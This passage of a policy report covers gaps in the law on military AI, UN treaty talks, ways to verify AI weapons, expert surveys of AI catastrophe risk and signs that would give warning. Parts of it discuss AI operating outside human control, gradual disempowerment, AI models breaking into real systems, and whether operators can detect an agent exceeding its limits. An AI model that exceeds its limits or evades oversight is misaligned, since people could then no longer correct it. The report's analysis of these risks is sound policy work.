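Under the European Union's AI Act, the world's best-known law on AI, regulators can fine a company that uses AI to infer its employees' emotions at work, with a few exceptions. The fine can be up to €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as choosing bombing targets, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor.

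The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends its image-recognition software to the police, the software must meet the Act's requirements for police use. A company that sells one model to both hospitals and armies must follow the Act for hospital use. This could make the military version safer too, but only as a side effect.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day. The convention excludes national defence. Governments may also choose not to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention sets up a conference of its members to monitor progress, but it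 does not create a court.

The exemptions have a reasonable basis. EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and a law designed for product safety is poorly suited to deciding when soldiers may kill. But European governments exempted the armed forces from these laws without agreeing on other rules for military AI. That leaves regulation to national parliaments, whose powers differ greatly.

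Germany's parliament must approve armed missions abroad, and its budget committee has long examined individual arms contracts worth more than €25 million. A committee like that could refuse to pay for a targeting system until the supplier agreed to an audit. Britain's Parliament has no legal right to a vote before the country goes to war. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Britain, like the United States, has promised to keep people involved in the use of these weapons, but it hasn't precisely defined them.

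### Can the United Nations agree on a treaty?

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, which would, in broad terms, prohibit autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully and regulate the others.

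The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The experts' mandate ran until a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Even if the conference adopts a new protocol, the protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that join. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none can be in force by the end of that year.

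The main military powers disagree with most other states, and to some extent with each other:

- **The United States** has preferred national policies and non-binding principles to a new treaty.
- **Russia** argues that existing law is enough.
- **China** has said that it supports a ban, but defined the forbidden weapons in 2018 as lethal systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Very few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would cost China little.
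- **More than 120 other states** support a binding treaty, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico. In September 2025 a group of 42 states said that the experts' draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are recommendations and are not binding. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2023. Informal agreements have also lost support. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of principles on military AI. The United States and China did not sign.

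The states that want a treaty could write one without the major powers, as others did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but it made the weapons disreputable and most countries gave them up. Supporters hope a ban on autonomous weapons would have the same effect. That became less likely in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. States under a similar threat would be reluctant to give up autonomous drones, which are probably more useful to them than mines.

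A treaty without the major powers could still settle definitions and bind countries that make components or host military bases. But it would leave out the countries most likely to fight a war large enough to threaten civilisation.

### What Trump and Xi left unwritten

The United States and China are the two countries whose restraint would matter most. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

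Both sides' public statements were vaguer. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but did not mention the specific promise about military decisions. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

Without a written text, nobody can tell what the promise covers. A human is "involved" whether an officer studies one target for two hours or approves a list of 1,000 names with one click. Bessent's version doesn't settle whether air defence is included. Neither a Chinese general nor the next American president can be expected to follow a commitment they have never seen in writing.

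Presidents Biden and Xi made an earlier, narrower and firmer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. That promise has no inspections or penalties either, but each government can quote the other's words if it becomes concerned, and officers on both sides know what their leaders have said.

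The most practical result of the 2026 talks may be a modest one, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the United States announced both after a summit in September. If two navies' drones exchanged fire in a strait, the channel would be too slow to prevent the first shots, but it could help prevent a second round if one side could quickly explain that its software had failed and the other believed it.

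On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed using Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

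The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States, China, Russia and India all belong to it, though Israel and Ukraine, which have used military AI extensively, do not. The compact also covers independent checks and disclosure of incidents, which the US-China statements lack. But the G20 can't enforce its decisions, and none of the compact's four subjects is specific to the armed forces. If governments copy the exemptions in Europe's AI laws, they could sign the compact without changing how they fight.

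### Why software is harder to count than missiles

New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check each side's declarations. This method suits missiles because they are large, take years to build and can't be in two places at once. A country hiding a forbidden missile would also have to hide the factory, the transport and the crew.

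Software has none of these features. Suppose a treaty bans drones that choose their own targets, and 10% of a country's drones run the forbidden program. If inspectors examine 30 drones at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Inspectors will find no violations, however many drones they examine, if a country can load a permitted program onto every drone in the hour before they arrive. The country can reload the forbidden program that evening.

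Governments also have a good reason not to show inspectors their code, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises tanks can work out how to disguise them. Even with full access, inspectors could not read through a neural network and predict what it will do in every battle.

A check doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. In the ten-year game between two rivals, cheating was worthwhile only if it stayed hidden for more than five years. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest that states could allow more intrusive inspections, limit a weapon's physical features, regulate observable behaviour, or restrict the computing power used for AI. Physical limits are the most similar to counting missiles, because inspectors can measure a drone's range and count its bombs. A fleet with few weapons and short range can do only limited damage,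 whatever software it runs.

Computing power is easier to monitor when it is used for the most capable AI models than for simpler ones. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of expensive, specialised chips that consume a lot of electricity. The software a drone uses to follow a vehicle, by contrast, runs on a small chip on board. Restrictions on computing power could therefore help control an AI that plans whole campaigns, but would do almost nothing to control cheap autonomous drones.

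Another proposal, from Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), is for armed forces to keep secure records showing that a person controlled each use of force, so that investigators can check after an attack. A mathematical technique called hashing could protect these records without revealing them. An army would run the record of each strike through a formula that produces a short code, and give only the code to an international body. If investigators later asked about a strike, the army would have to hand over the full record, and they would run it through the same formula. If even one letter had been changed, the result wouldn't match the code the army had submitted.

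This would stop an army from rewriting its records after a strike caused a scandal. It wouldn't stop an officer from entering false information at the time, or show how carefully the person who approved the strike had considered it. But if a missile had clearly hit a building and the army had deposited no code for the strike, investigators would know that the army had broken the rule, even without seeing the software. They would still need a government willing to hand over the record.

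Rules about visible behaviour need the least trust. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other, including a ban on mock attacks. Neither navy had to inspect the other's vessels, because a captain could see a violation from the bridge and report it. A rule that armed drones must stay several kilometres from crewed ships could work the same way, whatever software the drones ran.

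## How likely are these outcomes, and what would warn us?

The weakness of the rules matters more if a disaster is likely. Researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the typical answers range from under 0.1% to about 50%. Much of the gap arises because the surveys asked different people about different disasters over different periods.

### What the surveys found

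The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38% of respondents in the same survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

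About one in seven invited researchers took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the figures are too high. Who answers can greatly change the average. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a slightly altered version of the question was 50.5%.

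*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models, but their answers probably echo published polls of experts, so they add little evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI causes one:

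| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This differs from existential catastrophe. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, but the survivors might recover, as Europe did after worse plagues. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would not count. Nobody knows whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over a century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* could begin to answer this when its 2030 questions resolve.

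People who work on national security gave higher estimates on a broader question. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, 87% of whom had worked in government. The practitioners' median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. One in four gave at least a 10% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. The team recruited through professional networks, which may have favoured people already concerned about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work.

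AI researchers look much calmer when asked to name the one thing that worries them most. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put this question to 4,260 of them. Only 3% named existential risk, while nearly 11% named malicious use and 3.9% the concentration of power. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fake news, which is already happening. The answers date from mid-2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

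### Does anyone measure the separate routes?

An overall figure for "AI risk" doesn't measure the two risks in this report, because someone who answers 5% may be thinking only of a superintelligent machine taking over. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating them. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Over three rounds, they read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers.

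The closest questions in these surveys still fit the routes badly:

| Route | Closest question | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative collapse | None | None | Nobody asked about smaller harms that combine |
| Gradual disempowerment | Concern about people gradually ceding agency to AI (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 39% were concerned | Not a probability |
| Military AI | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 (Saeri and colleagues) | 21% | Combines armies with terrorists and criminal hackers |
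| Seizure of power | Catastrophe from power centralisation by 2030 (Saeri and colleagues) | 18% | Includes unequal sharing of AI's benefits |
| Seizure of power | At least two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, if progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | About 25% | Doesn't ask whether the change is permanent |

The percentages from Saeri and colleagues are high partly because their threshold was low. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina caused. The same category extends to "authoritarian lock-in", according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. An expert's 18% could therefore mostly reflect the chance of a bad recession or of permanent tyranny.

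Comparisons within the study are more useful than the totals. When the experts assumed that governments and companies made sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competitive races fell from about 17% to 7%, but the one for power centralisation fell only from 18% to 11%. One expert's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often those best placed to gain from it.

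The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. These forecasts support the idea that serious harm will come from ordinary use, but not the idea that the harm will accumulate.

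Researchers could easily write the missing question, which would ask how likely civilisation is to collapse by 2100 and never recover because of AI-caused harms that would not have been catastrophic individually.

### Earlier dates for powerful AI

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reported that its forecasts had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before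 2028. They argue that if AI able to replace top researchers is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause or substantially slow work on the most advanced systems.

The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. A surprise this large is a good reason to change the forecast but also to trust the model less, and the group hasn't settled on why the model failed. The group had earlier overestimated the pace of progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo,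 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

A date for powerful AI is not a probability of disaster. Two people can agree on 2027 and disagree completely about what follows, since one expects people to keep control of the technology and the other doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians give a rough idea of how much the date matters. Suppose, as a simplification, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and that r is the chance it is rapid. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is then

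r × 5% + (1 − r) × 1%

If r rises from 20% to 60%, a large change in expectations, the chance of catastrophe rises from 1.8% to 3.4%. Someone who thinks rapid progress is much more dangerous than these experts do would calculate a much bigger increase.

If superhuman AI arrives early, legislatures will have less time to write rules against the slower routes to catastrophe, and companies will have less time to build backups. But accumulative risk doesn't require superhuman AI, so a delay could also give dependence on today's systems more time to grow.

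### Why nobody can calculate the risk

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from its base rate, the frequency of fires in similar houses. Existential catastrophe has no base rate because it has never happened to humanity, and if it had caused extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Comparisons don't settle the matter, because the risk looks tiny if AI resembles earlier inventions, none of which ended civilisation, but the precedents are worse if it resembles the arrival of a more capable species. Some individual steps towards catastrophe do have base rates, including coups, power cuts and false missile warnings, but the step from a serious disaster to a permanent one does not.

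People often estimate the risk by multiplying the chances of each step in a chain of events, but this gives too low a total because it covers only one route to catastrophe. If four independent routes each have a 3% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is over 11%.

Multiplication also goes wrong if people treat linked steps as independent. Imagine four steps, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But suppose everything depends on how good the government is, and there is an even chance of a competent one, under which each step has a 10% chance, or a poor one, under which each has a 50% chance. Each step still has a 30% chance overall, yet the chance of all four is

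½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 3.1%

which is almost four times as high. Links can also make disaster less likely. If a serious accident alarms people into passing good laws, the harm in one step reduces the chance of the next, and simple multiplication gives too high an answer.

Combining estimates for separate risks causes a similar problem. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. If the others happened only when the most likely one did, the chance would be 21.5%, the estimate for that one alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer one.

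### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting less dramatic change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. New methods can appear quickly, but people adopt them slowly because organisations first have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. In areas such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. If AI follows this pattern, institutions will have decades to adapt.

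Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They favour better cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Anyone worried about accumulative risk could accept most of this advice, because Kasirzadeh describes a society that cannot recover quickly.

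The essay gives more weight to inequality, surveillance and democratic decline than to rogue machines. But it explicitly leaves out military AI, whose secrecy and competitive pressures need their own analysis. Its conclusions may therefore not apply to military systems such as Maven, even if they are right for hospitals and offices.

In two areas, evidence from 2026 counts against the claim that AI adoption is slow. If METR is right, AI companies have adopted their own products fast enough to speed up research. The American armed forces, which the essay doesn't cover, used AI to help choose targets in a major war. The claim has held up better elsewhere. More than a billion people use a chatbot each week, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a follow-up in September 2025 that user numbers are a poor measure of how deeply people have changed their work. The long fall in workers' share of American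 income began well before today's AI. Even in defence, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents saw staff training, data systems and slow purchasing, rather than the technology, as the main limits on adoption.

Institutions have adapted unevenly. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This strong measure came within weeks of forecasters giving even odds that a major Western government would restrict a model's release by 2030. The suspension didn't settle the forecasters' question, because the models had already been released. After AI models broke into real systems in July and August, a congressional subcommittee asked for a briefing and campaigners asked for a federal investigation. These requests are early steps towards correction, but neither creates a rule. The security practitioners said that no institution had a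 way to act on a sign that people were losing control of AI.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but would stop being one if companies developed and deployed strong general AI within a few years. The new forecasts are therefore an important test of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Even if AI that can replace top researchers arrives in 2027, much of the essay will still hold if hospitals and ministries need ten years to use it well, but its central claim will be wrong if they adopt it within months.

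### Has public opinion slowed anything?

Jedlička expects people to resist AI before it disempowers them, and many Americans do want it to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. Over half the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, also want to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

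There is little sign that these views have slowed deployment. President Trump opposes a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI, but few think either party would handle it better, so neither party has much to gain by promising a slowdown. Data centres may be the exception. They became an issue in major midterm races, and local opponents can fight a building in their town more easily than they can fight software.

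Company leaders changed their public position in September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). At least some of the pressure came from employees. One Anthropic researcher resigned that month, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to impose restraint. Two months after Amodei's call, METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed.

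The companies' promise to give evaluators access is still useful, because the public can check whether they keep it. A poll would count as having changed deployment if a company delayed a product or a legislature passed a binding limit, and the people responsible could not explain the decision by security or cost alone.

### Signs to watch

Since nobody can calculate the overall risk, it makes more sense to watch whether each part of the argument is becoming more or less true:

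| Stage of the argument | What to measure | More worrying | Less worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads into critical functions | Share of hospitals, banks and power companies that can work for a day without their main AI model | Falls each year | Stays high in surprise tests |
| Harm or dependence builds up | Time to recover from outages of similar size | Gets longer | Stays steady or gets shorter |
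| Institutions don't correct it | Incident reports, and what follows them | The same failure recurs with no new rule | Near misses lead to fixes before anyone is hurt |
| The result becomes permanent | Whether votes, court rulings and strikes still change policy | Governments ignore them without consequence | Leaders lose office and comply with rulings |
| Military AI raises the stakes | Share of AI-nominated targets that reviewers reject, and share of planted errors they catch | Both fall as the number of targets rises | Reviewers catch as many errors at high volume |
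| Military AI weakens oversight | Notice to legislatures of new uses, waivers and failures | Late, vague or missing | Prompt, with records that members can check |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. Suppose that 5% of the targets AI nominates are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors and never reject a correct target, so they reject 4% of nominations. A year later they reject only 0.8%. The software may have improved, so that only 1% of nominations are wrong and reviewers still catch 80% of them. Or 5% may still be wrong, and reviewers now catch only 16%. For the same number of nominations, 21 times as many wrong targets are attacked in the second case as in the first. Planting false nominations would show which explanation is right.

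Incident counts have a similar problem, because they rise both when AI fails more often and when staff become more willing to report failures. A rise in reported near misses is probably good news if injuries are falling, but a sudden drop in both is probably not if a government has just punished someone for reporting.

Collecting most of these measurements would require a law or a regulator, and the people with the data often have reasons to keep it private. The alternative is to wait for an accident bad enough to frighten everyone into action. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected warning events to prompt action before a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity. Vredenburgh doubts that waiting is a good plan, because the accident would have to be severe enough to produce strict limits but not so severe that society couldn't recover. A system that is slowly becoming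 fragile may not produce such an accident in time.

A warning also has to reach someone who can stop the system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents whether operators could detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. About 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.
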